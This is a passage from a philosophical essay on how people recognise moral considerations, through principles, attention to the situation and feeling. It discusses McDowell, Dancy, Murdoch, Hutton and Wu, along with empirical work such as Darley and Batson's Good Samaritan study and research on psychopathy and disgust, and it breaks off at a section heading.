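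Someone could try to close this gap with broader terms, such as a rule that depends on whether a patient's family is "appropriately concerned". Graff, who uses uncodifiability to argue against rule-based moral machines, replies that the same problem arises with the broader terms. Families show concern in many ways, including what they say, their tone of voice and how often they visit, and no list of rules could cover them all.

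McDowell defends the fourth premise by appeal to experience. He argues that however subtle a code is, cases will turn up in which its results strike even the person who wrote it as wrong, even if they haven't changed their mind. For the fifth premise, he returns to Wittgenstein's example of adding two. Even in arithmetic, people who continue a series correctly depend on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If they can depend on this sense and still get the sum right, the lack of a moral formula doesn't show that moral judgement is arbitrary. Children, too, learn from a few examples and some talk about them, then go on to new cases without being given a universal rule.

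The argument gives good reason to think that people can't recognise every moral consideration by applying principles. They can still recognise some this way, as Ruth did when she used a principle to find her broken promise.

A stronger reading of McDowell would challenge even that example. Ruth had to judge that her words in March amounted to a promise. If she said "I'll see what I can do about weekends", there may be no definition of promising that settles whether she promised, and any further rule for applying a definition would itself have to be applied. McDowell thinks some disputes of this kind end with one person asking, "But don't you see?"

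This shows that applying a principle always takes some uncodified skill. Deciding whether a remark was sarcastic or whether a stool is a chair also takes such skill, but the concepts of sarcasm and chairs are still useful, and so are moral concepts. Without the concept of a promise, Ruth could examine the conversation carefully and still not see why it was a reason to change the rota.

### Particularism and the generalist reply

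Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is a stronger thesis than uncodifiability. In the form Dancy at one time favoured, it holds that moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable supply of principles. His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts against an action in one case may count for it, or not count at all, in another. In Dancy's example, as Vaccarino Bremner describes it, causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be if the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person.

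Someone can accept uncodifiability and reject this kind of particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Richard Holton has developed a view that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Someone can also be a holist and believe in a finite code. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge hold that the importance of a promise varies with the context, but that rules can state when it varies.

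Someone can also be a holist about some features without being a holist about all of them. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weaker particularism on which some features always count in the same direction while others vary. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that the suffering an action causes to a non-rational being always counts against the action. If so, the pain an injection causes a dog counts against giving it, even when the benefit to the dog easily outweighs the pain. A holist about all features could say that the pain doesn't count at all in this case. People who hold these two views would usually agree about what to do, and a vet who had learnt to watch for pain would notice it on either view.

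McKeever and Ridge also argue for generalism, the view that morality depends on principles. People with practical wisdom reliably notice what is morally relevant, although their minds are limited. McKeever and Ridge argue that they could not do this if there were unmanageably many features to look out for, so the features must be few enough to put into rules. Tsu answers that a wise person only has to notice the relevant features that are present, and these are usually few. An experienced critic can see what matters in a painting without knowing everything that could matter in any painting. This is a fair reply, and generalists still need to produce the rules.

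It is hard to list every exception to a moral rule. A promise gives someone a reason to keep it, unless someone else forced them to make it. But force might be acceptable if it was the only way to get a promise not to harm the innocent. A promise to strangle a neighbour's cat gives no reason to strangle it, and a promise no longer gives a reason to keep it once the person who received it asks for it not to be kept. Tsu doubts that anyone could manage a set of rules that included all such exceptions. Generalists can instead adopt the open-ended rule that a promise counts in favour of keeping it unless there is a good explanation of why it doesn't. Tsu thinks this concedes the argument to particularists, who already accept such rules as useful defaults.

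Tsu's point has force as a reply about what makes actions right or wrong, because an open-ended rule doesn't explain why a promise loses its importance when it does. But the encyclopedia distinguishes two kinds of principle. Standards explain why actions are right, and guides help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is little help to an investor, while "Have a diversified portfolio" explains less but is a much better guide. A guide can be useful even if people need judgement to apply it.

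An open-ended rule is enough of a guide for recognising moral considerations. When Ruth finds the promise, the rule gives her grounds to stop and ask whether anything has cancelled it. She doesn't need a complete list of possible answers first.

### Unseen harms and unnamed features

The propositional route is most valuable when there is nothing to see or feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral reasoning describes a medical researcher who notices that someone is ill and could divert resources to caring for them. Doing so would slow the research and harm people who will have the same illness in future. The researcher can see the person who is ill now, but can learn about the future patients only by inference. Much the same is true of people in distant countries and later generations. Formosa points out that being sensitive to their claims also involves taking their perspective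 and caring about them, but this requires first having some belief about how an action will affect them.

Statistical harms are similar. Suppose Ruth's part-time staff work 30 per cent of the team's hours but have done 60 per cent of its weekend shifts over a year. No single rota looks unfair, and none of the part-timers is upset, because nobody has compared the totals. Ruth could discover the pattern by counting the shifts and applying the concept of a fair share. The figures would give her a reason to find out whether she had treated anyone unfairly, though they wouldn't prove it, since the part-timers might have asked for weekends.

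This way of recognising moral considerations can't make up for a missing belief. If Ruth never notices that Sam has gone quiet, she has nothing to bring under the concept of distress. It can also fail when she has noticed everything but has no suitable concept.

People can sometimes recognise the moral considerations in a new situation by comparing it with familiar ones. When they first had to decide whether to enforce surrogate-motherhood contracts, they could compare them with agreements with babysitters, which are clearly acceptable, or with prostitutes, which are more doubtful. They could already describe the features that suggested each comparison, namely payment for childcare and payment for the intimate use of someone's body. Such analogies are much harder to find when nobody has described the relevant feature. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, a manager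 could check a complaint against every offence in the staff handbook and find nothing that fitted.

Principles can change to take in such features. Kant distinguished determining judgement, in which a person applies a concept they already have, from reflective judgement, in which they start from a particular case and look for a concept to fit it. Vaccarino Bremner draws on this distinction to argue that people use reflective judgement in ethics too, and revise their principles when a case doesn't fit the ones they have. But someone has to notice that it doesn't fit. Once people had the term "sexual harassment", a manager with no experience of it could learn from others what to look for and then recognise harassment in a written complaint, much as Ruth finds the promise in her records.

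## Recognising moral considerations through attention to the situation

Ruth can't use her concepts and principles to work out what is wrong with the rota meeting until she notices who is missing from the invitation and connects that with what she knows about her colleagues.

### Endsley's three levels

Research on aviation offers a way to divide this task into parts. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley distinguished three levels of situation awareness: noticing the elements of a situation, grasping what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might notice a strong headwind and a low fuel reading, realise that the plane is burning more fuel than planned, and foresee that it will not reach its destination.

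In the rota case, the levels look like this:

1. Ruth notices that the invitation went to everyone on the team except one colleague.
2. She realises that the missing colleague is the only person likely to object to the rota.
3. She foresees that nobody will speak against it, that she will take their silence as agreement, and that her colleague will hear about it too late to change anything.

Ruth can fail at any of these levels. A missing name is especially hard to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to it. She might see the gap but assume it was a typing error, without thinking about her colleague's views. Or she might understand that the objector will be away, but not foresee that she will later tell her own manager that the whole team agreed. The levels can also come in a different order. If Ruth had already wondered who would object to the new rota, she would have looked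 for that person's name.

However, none of this is specifically moral. Suppose Ruth's predecessor deliberately left likely objectors off meeting invitations. He noticed who was missing, understood why it mattered to the outcome, and correctly predicted that the meeting would be quiet. If he thought of the absences only as convenient, he had excellent situation awareness but had not recognised the moral consideration.

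### The passenger and the mother-in-law

Two examples from philosophy help to distinguish missing a fact from missing its importance. The first comes from Lawrence Blum, and *Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) builds on it. John and Joan are sitting on an underground train, and a woman in her thirties is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman but isn't paying her much attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable.

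John has missed the fact that the woman is struggling, and he might stand up at once if Joan pointed it out. Pointing it out would not help a passenger who had already noticed her discomfort but gave it little thought, because he would know the fact without seeing it as a reason to offer his seat.

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a mother who feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unrefined and tiresomely childish. She always behaves perfectly towards her, so nobody else could tell. Murdoch supposes that the young couple have since emigrated, or that the wife has died, so the mother has nothing new to observe. But she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and goes back over what she knows. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish.

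The mother-in-law always knew how the young woman talked and behaved, but she had misunderstood what this conduct amounted to, and so had been unjust to her in thought. The line between facts and their importance isn't perfectly sharp here, since looking again may also have reminded her of kind acts she had overlooked. A kinder view also isn't always more accurate. She could be deceiving herself, and Murdoch allows that some observers would say so.

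Murdoch's example also broadens the idea of attention, because the mother-in-law attends to her memories, perhaps for months, rather than to a scene in front of her. *An Ethics of Attention*, a thesis on Simone Weil, traces McDowell's conception of virtue as a sensitivity back through Murdoch to Weil. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, likewise treats moral perception as a process that involves imagination, not just the registering of properties such as wrongness.

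### Two accounts of moral perception

Contentful moral perception is one of two views that philosophers may have in mind when they compare moral sensitivity to perception. It holds that a person's experience can itself represent a moral property, such as wrongness, along with colours and shapes. A skilled forester may see a tree as a Scots pine without working it out from the bark and needles. In the same way, someone who comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for fun might see that this is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives this example and points out that the view would explain how people who never theorise about ethics can have justified moral beliefs.

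One objection to the idea that people can perceive wrongness is that they perceive only what affects their senses. When someone witnesses an attack, light from the attacker's fist reaches their eyes, but wrongness doesn't seem to cause anything. The philosopher Justin McBrayer replies that this depends on what moral properties are. If wrongness is a natural property, it can have effects like any other. If it is more like a colour, people can perceive it through the ordinary properties it depends on.

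Another objection is that wrongness has no characteristic look. A burglar carrying a television out of a house may look just like the owner's brother collecting it for repair. Reviewing the debate in *Seeing Wrongness*, Toribio (2024) notes that a passer-by who watches youths set fire to a cat and sees nothing wrong does not seem to have a defect of vision.

Vance and Werner propose attentional moral perception as a more modest alternative. They claim that people's perceptual attention tends to go to morally relevant features, and that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements and decisions. Joan attends to the woman's posture and face, which are ordinary visible things, and need not see a property of wrongness or kindness. According to Vance and Werner, this is enough to explain why good people notice what others miss, recognise that a situation calls for moral thought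 before they apply any theory to it, and make fewer mistakes about things like suffering.

On the attentional account, we don't have to say what wrongness looks like, but the account doesn't yet cover Ruth's missing colleague, who is out of sight, so Ruth has to attend to something the colleague once said. In *A Virtue of Attention*, Wu follows the psychologist William James in defining attention more broadly, as mentally selecting a target in order to deal with it. The target can be an object, a memory or a thought. On this definition, Ruth and the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example both attend in the same sense as Joan.

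### Experiments on attention

Vance and Werner cite experiments that vary widely in how well they support their account. In one, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, near the limit of what people can consciously see. Participants identified moral words such as "justice" and "victim" more often and more quickly than other words of the same length and frequency. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how emotionally charged the words were.

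Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl then found the same effect with words about fashion and words about transport. Toribio concludes that the original result mainly concerns memory. Reading "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse", and reading one moral word in a list may likewise make people quicker to recognise the others. This objection is convincing, since few people would take the fashion result as evidence of a special visual sensitivity to fashion. Even without this objection, recognising the word "victim" is very different from noticing a victim whom nobody has labelled.

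Another experiment used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer is conscious of only one at a time. Eric Anderson and colleagues first showed people neutral faces, each captioned with something the person had done, such as throwing a chair at a classmate or helping an old lady across the street. When the faces later appeared without captions, viewers were conscious of those paired with bad behaviour for longer.

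Toribio attributes this to a general tendency to attend to and remember negative information. However, Anderson and colleagues report that these faces also dominated over faces paired with emotive information that wasn't about social behaviour, and negativity alone can't easily explain that. The result could still reflect an interest in people who might cause trouble, whether or not they have done anything immoral. Vance and Werner acknowledge that the researchers did not analyse immoral acts separately from other unpleasant ones.

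Mathieu Garon and colleagues tracked people's eyes while showing them picture stories about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Participants who looked at the faces more often justified their decisions in ways that scored higher on an established scheme. In a follow-up, those who looked at a face sooner also made more socially adaptive decisions. Both patterns held for autistic and non-autistic participants. This fits the attentional account, but people who already care about others might both look at faces more and give better justifications.

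In a study of cheating, Guy Hochman and colleagues showed participants two patterns of dots that were identical except that one had some dots missing. They asked participants always to choose the side with more dots. In some trials the researchers paid for accuracy, but in others they paid for choosing a particular side, which gave participants a reason to cheat. Participants looked less at the gaps when they weren't paid for accuracy, and also when they answered wrongly.

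Vance and Werner count the gaps as morally relevant because they help to determine whether an answer is a case of cheating. If they are right, the money drew people's attention away from the morally relevant feature. The study supports a link between attention and conduct, but it gives little reason to think that people naturally attend to what morality requires.

The best evidence that attention affects decisions comes from a study of generosity by Yi Yang Teoh and colleagues. Participants accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner, and if they rejected one, each person got $50. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. With 10 seconds, the first look made no difference. In some trials the researchers chose at random which payoff participants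 had to look at first, and this too changed how generous they were. Generous people's habit of looking at their partner's payoff first therefore can't explain the whole effect.

### From attending to recognising

Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, objects that attending to a fact isn't enough to recognise its moral importance. Vance and Werner's account explains how Joan becomes aware that the woman is uncomfortable. But no moral conclusion follows from a purely non-moral fact like this one, so Joan needs some further ability to get from the woman's discomfort to a judgement about what she should do. For the same reason, Hutton thinks attention can't explain how an experience overturns someone's moral beliefs, and proposes that emotion can.

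Hutton adds that many relevant facts aren't perceptible. For example, a politician's remark may contain a coded racial insult. Even a listener who attends to every word can recognise it only if they know something about recent history and how people use the phrase.

One could reply that Joan's moral beliefs explain how she gets from noticing discomfort to recognising a reason to help. She believes that other people's discomfort is a reason to help them, and she applies this belief to the discomfort she notices. This is plausible for ordinary cases, and attention is still essential, since John may hold the same belief but stay in his seat because he doesn't notice the discomfort. But this reply makes the situational route depend on the propositional one, and it doesn't explain cases where a person has no suitable principle.

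A defender could also reply that moral understanding already helps determine what Joan attends to. Vance and Werner allow that moral judgements may shape perception over time. Toribio develops this idea using the philosopher Jessie Munton's account of prejudice, on which some information comes to a prejudiced person's mind too readily. For example, someone may compliment a fluent colleague on her English because the first thing that comes to mind is that she is foreign. Toribio argues that a virtuous person's mind organises information around moral categories instead. This explains well why Joan notices the woman's discomfort, but only if Joan already has some grasp of why discomfort matters, and Hutton's objection is about how she could have acquired it.

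A bolder reply is that Joan doesn't need to draw a conclusion at all. Perhaps seeing the woman's discomfort as a reason is just attending to it in a way that makes Joan ready to get up. But readiness to act can't be enough, because a pickpocket might also attend to the woman's full hands and be ready to act on what he sees. A defender of this reply would have to say that Joan's readiness is the right kind because it is a readiness to help, and then explain how she acquired it.

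Hutton's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that attention to non-moral facts is enough for recognising moral considerations, but it doesn't show that attention is unnecessary. Hutton agrees that attentional moral perception is part of a competent moral agent's psychology and that it explains the three abilities Vance and Werner describe.

### Attunement as a readiness to attend

A more recent account, Wu's *Attunement and Reason* (2026), addresses how a person acquires the right readiness. Wu defines attunement as an agent's readiness to attend to a target, applies the idea to moral reasons, and distinguishes it from perceptual sensitivity. For example, Ruth can see well enough to read every name on the invitation, but she may not be ready to notice which name is missing.

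Wu starts from Donald Davidson's causal theory of action. Davidson observed that a person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one. For example, Ruth might have reason to walk over to Sam's desk both because Sam has gone quiet and because the printer is next to it. If she goes out of concern for Sam, that is because her concern, not her need for the printer, causes her to go. Wu uses this causal structure to argue that people can act on a reason only if they attend to it. Attunement comes earlier in the structure, as a psychological state that biases people towards attending to some reasons over others.

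Wu uses this to explain how, on McDowell's account, one reason can "silence" the others for a virtuous person. McDowell contrasts the virtuous person with the continent person, who does the right thing but has to resist temptation, and the incontinent person, who gives in. In terms of attunement, they could differ partly in what they are ready to attend to. A virtuous manager who sees that a promise settles the question would no longer be drawn to the convenience of breaking it, while a continent manager would keep the promise but continue to think about the convenience.

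To explain how people become attuned, Wu compares practical wisdom with medical skill. Doctors know how healthy and diseased bodies are structured, which prepares them to notice an image's gist, or overall character, as well as its details. Wu's earlier seminar paper describes recordings in which people with different levels of medical training moved their eyes differently while searching the same X-rays for anomalies. Wu suggests that practically wise people are similarly attuned to the moral gist of a situation because they know how such situations are structured. This could explain how Ruth might notice that the main objector is missing from a meeting. If she knows what a fair consultation is like, the meeting may seem wrong to her before she has checked the list.

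Studies of breast screening support the medical half of the comparison. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that expert radiologists can distinguish normal from abnormal mammograms after half a second. People without training did no better than chance, even with unlimited viewing time. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on images that included mammograms of women whose cancer was diagnosed only at a later screening. The radiologists could detect something abnormal before any signs of cancer were visible.

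But these first impressions are quite unreliable. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* describes 39 radiologists who each viewed the same images twice, for half a second each time. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, only 13 reached 0.6, the researchers' minimum for reliability, and none reached 0.75, the threshold for good reliability. Agreement between radiologists was lower still, at 0.31. An expert's sense that something is wrong is therefore a weak basis for a verdict, though it is a reason to look again.

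The moral half of the comparison is harder to support. Radiologists can eventually find out which patients had cancer and correct their impressions, but Ruth may never learn that a quiet meeting was unfair, particularly if the colleague she left out doesn't complain. Ten years of running meetings could therefore make her more confident without making her better at noticing unfairness.

### The Good Samaritan experiment

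Even a morally sensitive person may notice less when in a hurry. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested this with an experiment based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite (a temple official) pass by an injured man before a Samaritan stops to help. They analysed the behaviour of 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary.

Each student prepared a short talk, either about the parable or about jobs for seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others that the recording assistant was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed an actor slumped in a doorway with his head down and eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

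Sixteen of the 40 offered some kind of help, which included telling someone else about the man. The rates fell steeply as the hurry increased:

| Degree of hurry | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| Low | 63% |
| Intermediate | 45% |
| High | 10% |

The percentages and averages in the paper imply that the groups contained just 8, 22 and 10 students, so only one of the most hurried students helped. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of its size.

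Fifty-three per cent of the students who were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect. It therefore does not establish that thinking about the parable makes no difference, although people often cite it as showing this. The experiment does show that having a relevant principle in mind does not guarantee acting on it, since on several occasions a student on his way to talk about the parable stepped over the man in the doorway.

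The helping rates don't show whether hurry stopped the students from noticing that the man might need help or only from helping him. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned him as possibly in need, but Darley and Batson report that some said they had not worked this out as they walked past. In Endsley's terms, these students had noticed a man in a doorway without grasping what his posture and groaning together meant. Darley and Batson thought that hurrying might have delayed either the realisation that he might need help or the feeling for him that normally goes with it.

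Other students seemed anxious when they arrived, and Darley and Batson concluded that these students had decided not to stop. The experimenter was depending on them to get to the other building quickly, so they had reasons both to stop and to keep going. They had recognised the man's possible need, and if they went wrong, it was in judgement or motivation.

The published scores show roughly how the ten most hurried students divided. The researchers gave 0 to a student who failed to notice that the man might be in need, 1 to one who noticed but offered no help, and 2 to 5 for increasing amounts of help. The ten students scored 7 points in total, and the averages for the two kinds of talk imply that the one who helped scored between 2 and 4. The other nine therefore shared 3 to 5 points, so three to five of them noticed that the man might be in need but offered no help, and four to six failed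 to notice.

Both explanations therefore seem right, for different students. The scores are imprecise, since the researchers sometimes relied on a later questionnaire to tell who had noticed, and students who had walked past a sick man had a motive to say they hadn't realised. Also, only three students in the unhurried group didn't help, which is too few to establish how much hurry increased the failures to notice. The study of generosity under time pressure makes such an effect more plausible, since people with little time relied more on whatever they saw first.

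Failing to notice is not always an excuse. Wu describes a father who leaves his toddler by a swimming pool while he goes indoors to check the score of a match. The child falls in while the mother is walking home from work on the other side of the garden wall. Neither parent can see this happen, but the father has failed in his duty to the child, and it is far less clear that the mother has. If Ruth rushes to send the invitation because she wants to leave for her holiday, she is more like the father, since she could have taken a minute to read the list.

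## Recognising moral considerations through feeling

Ruth felt uneasy about Sam's silence before she had any idea what was wrong. If her unease was a way of recognising a moral consideration, and not just a well-timed unpleasant sensation, it must have been about something and capable of being right or wrong about it.

### How an emotion can fit its object

Philosophers distinguish an emotion's target from its formal object. The target is what the emotion is about, such as a bear. The formal object is the feature that a type of emotion presents its targets as having, which for fear is danger. To be afraid of a bear is therefore to appraise it as dangerous, and the fear is fitting if the bear really is dangerous. According to *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* (Hutton, 2025), indignation likewise fits a deed that is wrongful, and guilt fits a wrong for which the person feeling it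 is to blame.

An appraisal of this kind is not a belief. A nervous passenger can fear a flight while believing it is safe. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, points out that this passenger is less irrational than someone who believes both that the flight is safe and that it isn't. The fear is more like an optical illusion in which two identical patches of grey still look different to someone who has measured them.

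The target of Ruth's unease is Sam's silence, which she appraises as a sign of something wrong that she ought to look into. Her unease is fitting if Sam has gone quiet because the weekend shifts have hurt him, but not if he is following a football match on his phone under the table. The appraisal is vague, so it can be correct without pointing to the promise she made in March. If she then remembers the promise and feels guilty, her guilt has a more definite target, which is her own conduct.

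Whether an emotion is fitting does not depend on whether it is welcome. Ruth might be better off without the feeling an hour before her holiday, but that is no evidence that Sam is all right.

An emotion can also be fitting by luck. If Ruth felt uneasy before every meeting, her unease would be fitting this time but would give her no information about Sam. Her unease is informative only if she is more likely to feel it when something is wrong than when nothing is. This is plausible if she has worked with Sam for years, because emotions respond to memory and background knowledge as well as to what a person can see. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* adds that an emotion keeps a person's attention on its target while they take in more about it. For example, someone who bristles at an apparent insult may notice the speaker's wry smile and calm down.

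Many negative feelings are not moral. Kauppinen, an impatient driver, resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, but doesn't expect everyone else to resent them. When another driver cuts him up, he does expect anyone to share his reaction. He thinks this expectation makes a feeling moral. By this test, Ruth's unease is moral if she would think less of a manager who noticed Sam's silence and didn't care.

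### Three claims about feeling

Sentimentalism is the family of views that give feeling a leading role in morality. It includes three easily confused claims that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as logically independent: feelings cause people to recognise what matters morally, feelings justify moral beliefs, and feelings are part of what makes things matter morally.

The causal claim is psychological, so it could be true even if feelings were a poor guide. Too much coffee, for example, might make Ruth uneasy and lead her to believe that something was wrong. The claim could also be true indirectly. The philosopher Shaun Nichols suggests that people treat a rule as moral, and not just conventional, when it forbids something that already upsets them. Once they have the rule, they can apply it calmly. Ruth could then find the broken promise in her records without feeling anything,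 though she would care about promises only because broken ones had once made her angry.

Michael Brady objects to the claim about justification because people ask for reasons for emotions in a way that they don't for perceptions. Nobody asks Ruth why she sees a chair, but if she says she is uneasy about Sam, a colleague may well ask why, and she will mention his silence. Brady concludes that the justification comes from the facts behind the feeling, and none of it from the feeling itself. Robert Cowan replies that the emotion adds something to these facts, because it presents Sam's silence as a reason to act. His reply is enough to show that Ruth's unease justifies her in looking into the matter, but it is less clear that unease alone could justify her in believing that she has wronged Sam.

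The third claim, the "making" view of feeling, is that Sam's silence has moral weight partly because of how people respond to it. A simple version implies that slavery would become right if people came to approve of it, whereas it seems more natural to say that people would have become worse. Some sentimentalists therefore hold that moral weight depends on what an impartial and well-informed observer would feel. David Enoch asks why anyone should consult such an observer, unless impartial and informed people are better at detecting something that is already there. A follower of David Hume can reply that people correct their feelings for bias because they would otherwise constantly disagree with one another.

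We can accept that people recognise moral considerations through feeling without settling this dispute. Christine Tappolet, for instance, holds that emotions make people aware of values that exist independently of them.

### The argument from moral conversion

The argument from moral conversion is meant to show that emotions can do more than reflect beliefs people already hold. If they only reflected those beliefs, they would add little to moral sensitivity.

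In *A Confession*, Leo Tolstoy recalls that as a young man he believed in an ethics of progress, which allowed for executions when they helped society to advance. Then he watched a man die by guillotine in Paris. He writes that he understood, "not just with my intellect but with my whole being", that no theory of progress could justify what he had seen. He gave up the theory along with his view of executions. Hutton's argument from this case runs roughly as follows:

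1. Before he saw the execution, Tolstoy sincerely believed that some executions were right.
2. Watching one led him to believe that it was wrong.
3. He learnt no non-moral fact that counted against his old view, since he already knew what a guillotine does.
4. He did not infer the new belief from his old ones, which supported the opposite conclusion.
5. So the new belief came from some other mental state, which presented the execution as wrong.
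6. The best candidate for that state is his horror.

Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, supports the last step with variations on a similar case. Fred is a utilitarian who has concluded, after careful thought, that slavery would be justified in a few unusual circumstances. He abandons utilitarianism while watching *Roots*, a 1977 television series about American slavery. Barney shares Fred's original views and understands what the characters think and feel, but he lacks emotional empathy and watches the series unmoved. Hutton thinks Barney would go on applying his principles. Wilma reads the novel instead, so she sees only print, but she is as moved as Fred and changes her mind as he did. The change of mind seems to depend on the emotion and not on seeing or hearing anything.

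One could reply that the emotion causes people to perceive wrongness, and this perception changes their minds. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton objects that this adds an unnecessary step and that it is hard to say what Wilma perceives. In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, Hutton is more open to the idea that emotions shape perception this way, but holds that such perceptions can justify beliefs only if the emotions behind them are in good order. On either account, the conversion depends on the emotion.

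The third premise is open to doubt, because Tolstoy may have learnt something. He could have known that a guillotine cuts off heads without knowing how a man looks as he walks towards one. But what he learnt would have counted against his theory only if it had enough weight under that theory. If deaths were acceptable under the theory for the sake of progress, the fear that came before them presumably was too.

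The fourth premise is weaker. Nicholas Sturgeon argues that Fred must have held anti-utilitarian principles all along without realising it, and that he converted by working out the contradiction. Hutton calls this needlessly uncharitable to Fred and everyone else who changes their mind. But people often hold conflicting beliefs, so Sturgeon's explanation is not especially uncharitable. Tolstoy, who grew up in the Orthodox Church, may have kept a childhood conviction that killing is wrong long after he stopped thinking about it.

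Sturgeon still has to explain why watching an execution revived this conviction when years of argument had not, and horror is the obvious explanation. The argument therefore gives good support to the claim that emotions cause people to recognise moral considerations they would otherwise deny. It gives weaker support to the claim that emotions independently justify moral beliefs, because the horror may have revived a belief that was justified by something else. Tolstoy was also writing more than twenty years later, though a letter he wrote on the day of the execution records the same revulsion.

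An emotion can be independent of a person's beliefs and still be wrong. For example, a medical student may feel horror at her first operation even though surgery is not immoral. The argument from conversion shows at most that emotions can conflict with a person's beliefs, and it takes further evidence to show which is right.

Sometimes a feeling conflicts with a moral belief without changing it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. On Kauppinen's reading, Huck's acute discomfort at letting Jim down moves him to lie to the slave-catchers, although he never stops believing that he is doing wrong. Huck has registered a consideration that his principles leave out.

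### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

Barney is imaginary, and Hutton's prediction about him relies on research into psychopathy, whose features include shallow emotion and a lack of empathy and remorse. If people need feeling to recognise moral considerations, those with psychopathy should be bad at recognising them.

Many researchers have tested this with the moral/conventional task, in which participants judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in the underlying distinction to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but still object to hitting and pulling hair.

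In 1995, James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals and to ten other offenders. The psychopathic group did not reliably distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Surprisingly, they tended to treat everything, from hitting to breaches of convention, as wrong whatever anyone in authority said. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders when explaining why an act was wrong. One explanation is that people who don't empathise with victims can't see suffering as a reason that holds regardless of the rules, and so can't tell which rules rest on it. Another, which Blair considered, is that patients who hoped for release condemned everything to seem reformed.

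In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the task that prevents this strategy. They told participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to say which, so participants could no longer condemn everything. Among 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

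This study is much larger than Blair's and removes the most obvious alternative explanation, so Blair's result is no longer a safe basis for saying that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. But the task uses familiar kinds of wrong, so a prisoner could answer correctly because he knew which acts other people condemn, just as a colour-blind person can know that ripe tomatoes are red. The study is good evidence that people with blunted emotions can have moral knowledge, but weak evidence about whether they would notice a moral consideration nobody had taught them to look for.

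Other research suggests a narrower problem. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* notes that several studies using standard moral dilemmas found no impairment, and suggests that people can answer such dilemmas by applying abstract principles. Its own experiments, on members of the public, tested judgements about causing fear and causing physical harm separately, and found that psychopathic traits affected those about fear. If this holds up, a manager with such traits might know that breaking promises is wrong, yet see little wrong with making Sam afraid to speak.

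Even a clear deficit in psychopaths' moral judgement would not prove that a lack of feeling caused it. Heidi Maibom and Joshua May argue that psychopaths' problems with moral judgement come mainly from faults in their reasoning. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who reason equally well but differ in how much they feel.

### Experiments on disgust

Researchers have also tested the causal claim by inducing incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the act participants are judging, and checking whether they judge the act more harshly. In a well-known 2008 experiment, Simone Schnall and colleagues did this with a foul smell.

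Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled fifty published and unpublished studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. An effect of this size would make the average disgusted participant harsher than about 54 per cent of participants who were not disgusted, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. When they corrected for this, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

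The effect was strongest for tastes and smells, and Hutton quotes their conclusion that it was reliable in those studies. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, those who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly. But Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) combined eleven repetitions of this experiment, with a total of 1,137 participants, and found no reliable effect. This casts doubt on the effect for tastes, though it may still hold for smells.

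May takes such results as evidence against giving feeling a leading role in moral judgement. They are evidence against the idea that any burst of disgust will turn into condemnation, but incidental disgust is a poor proxy for the emotions that matter here. Ruth's unease is about Sam. If disgust at a blocked drain made her think worse of him, it would interfere with her moral sensitivity. The weak results are in one way reassuring for people who trust their emotions, because they suggest that smells and tastes interfere with moral judgement less than psychologists once thought.

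### Biased feelings and how to check them

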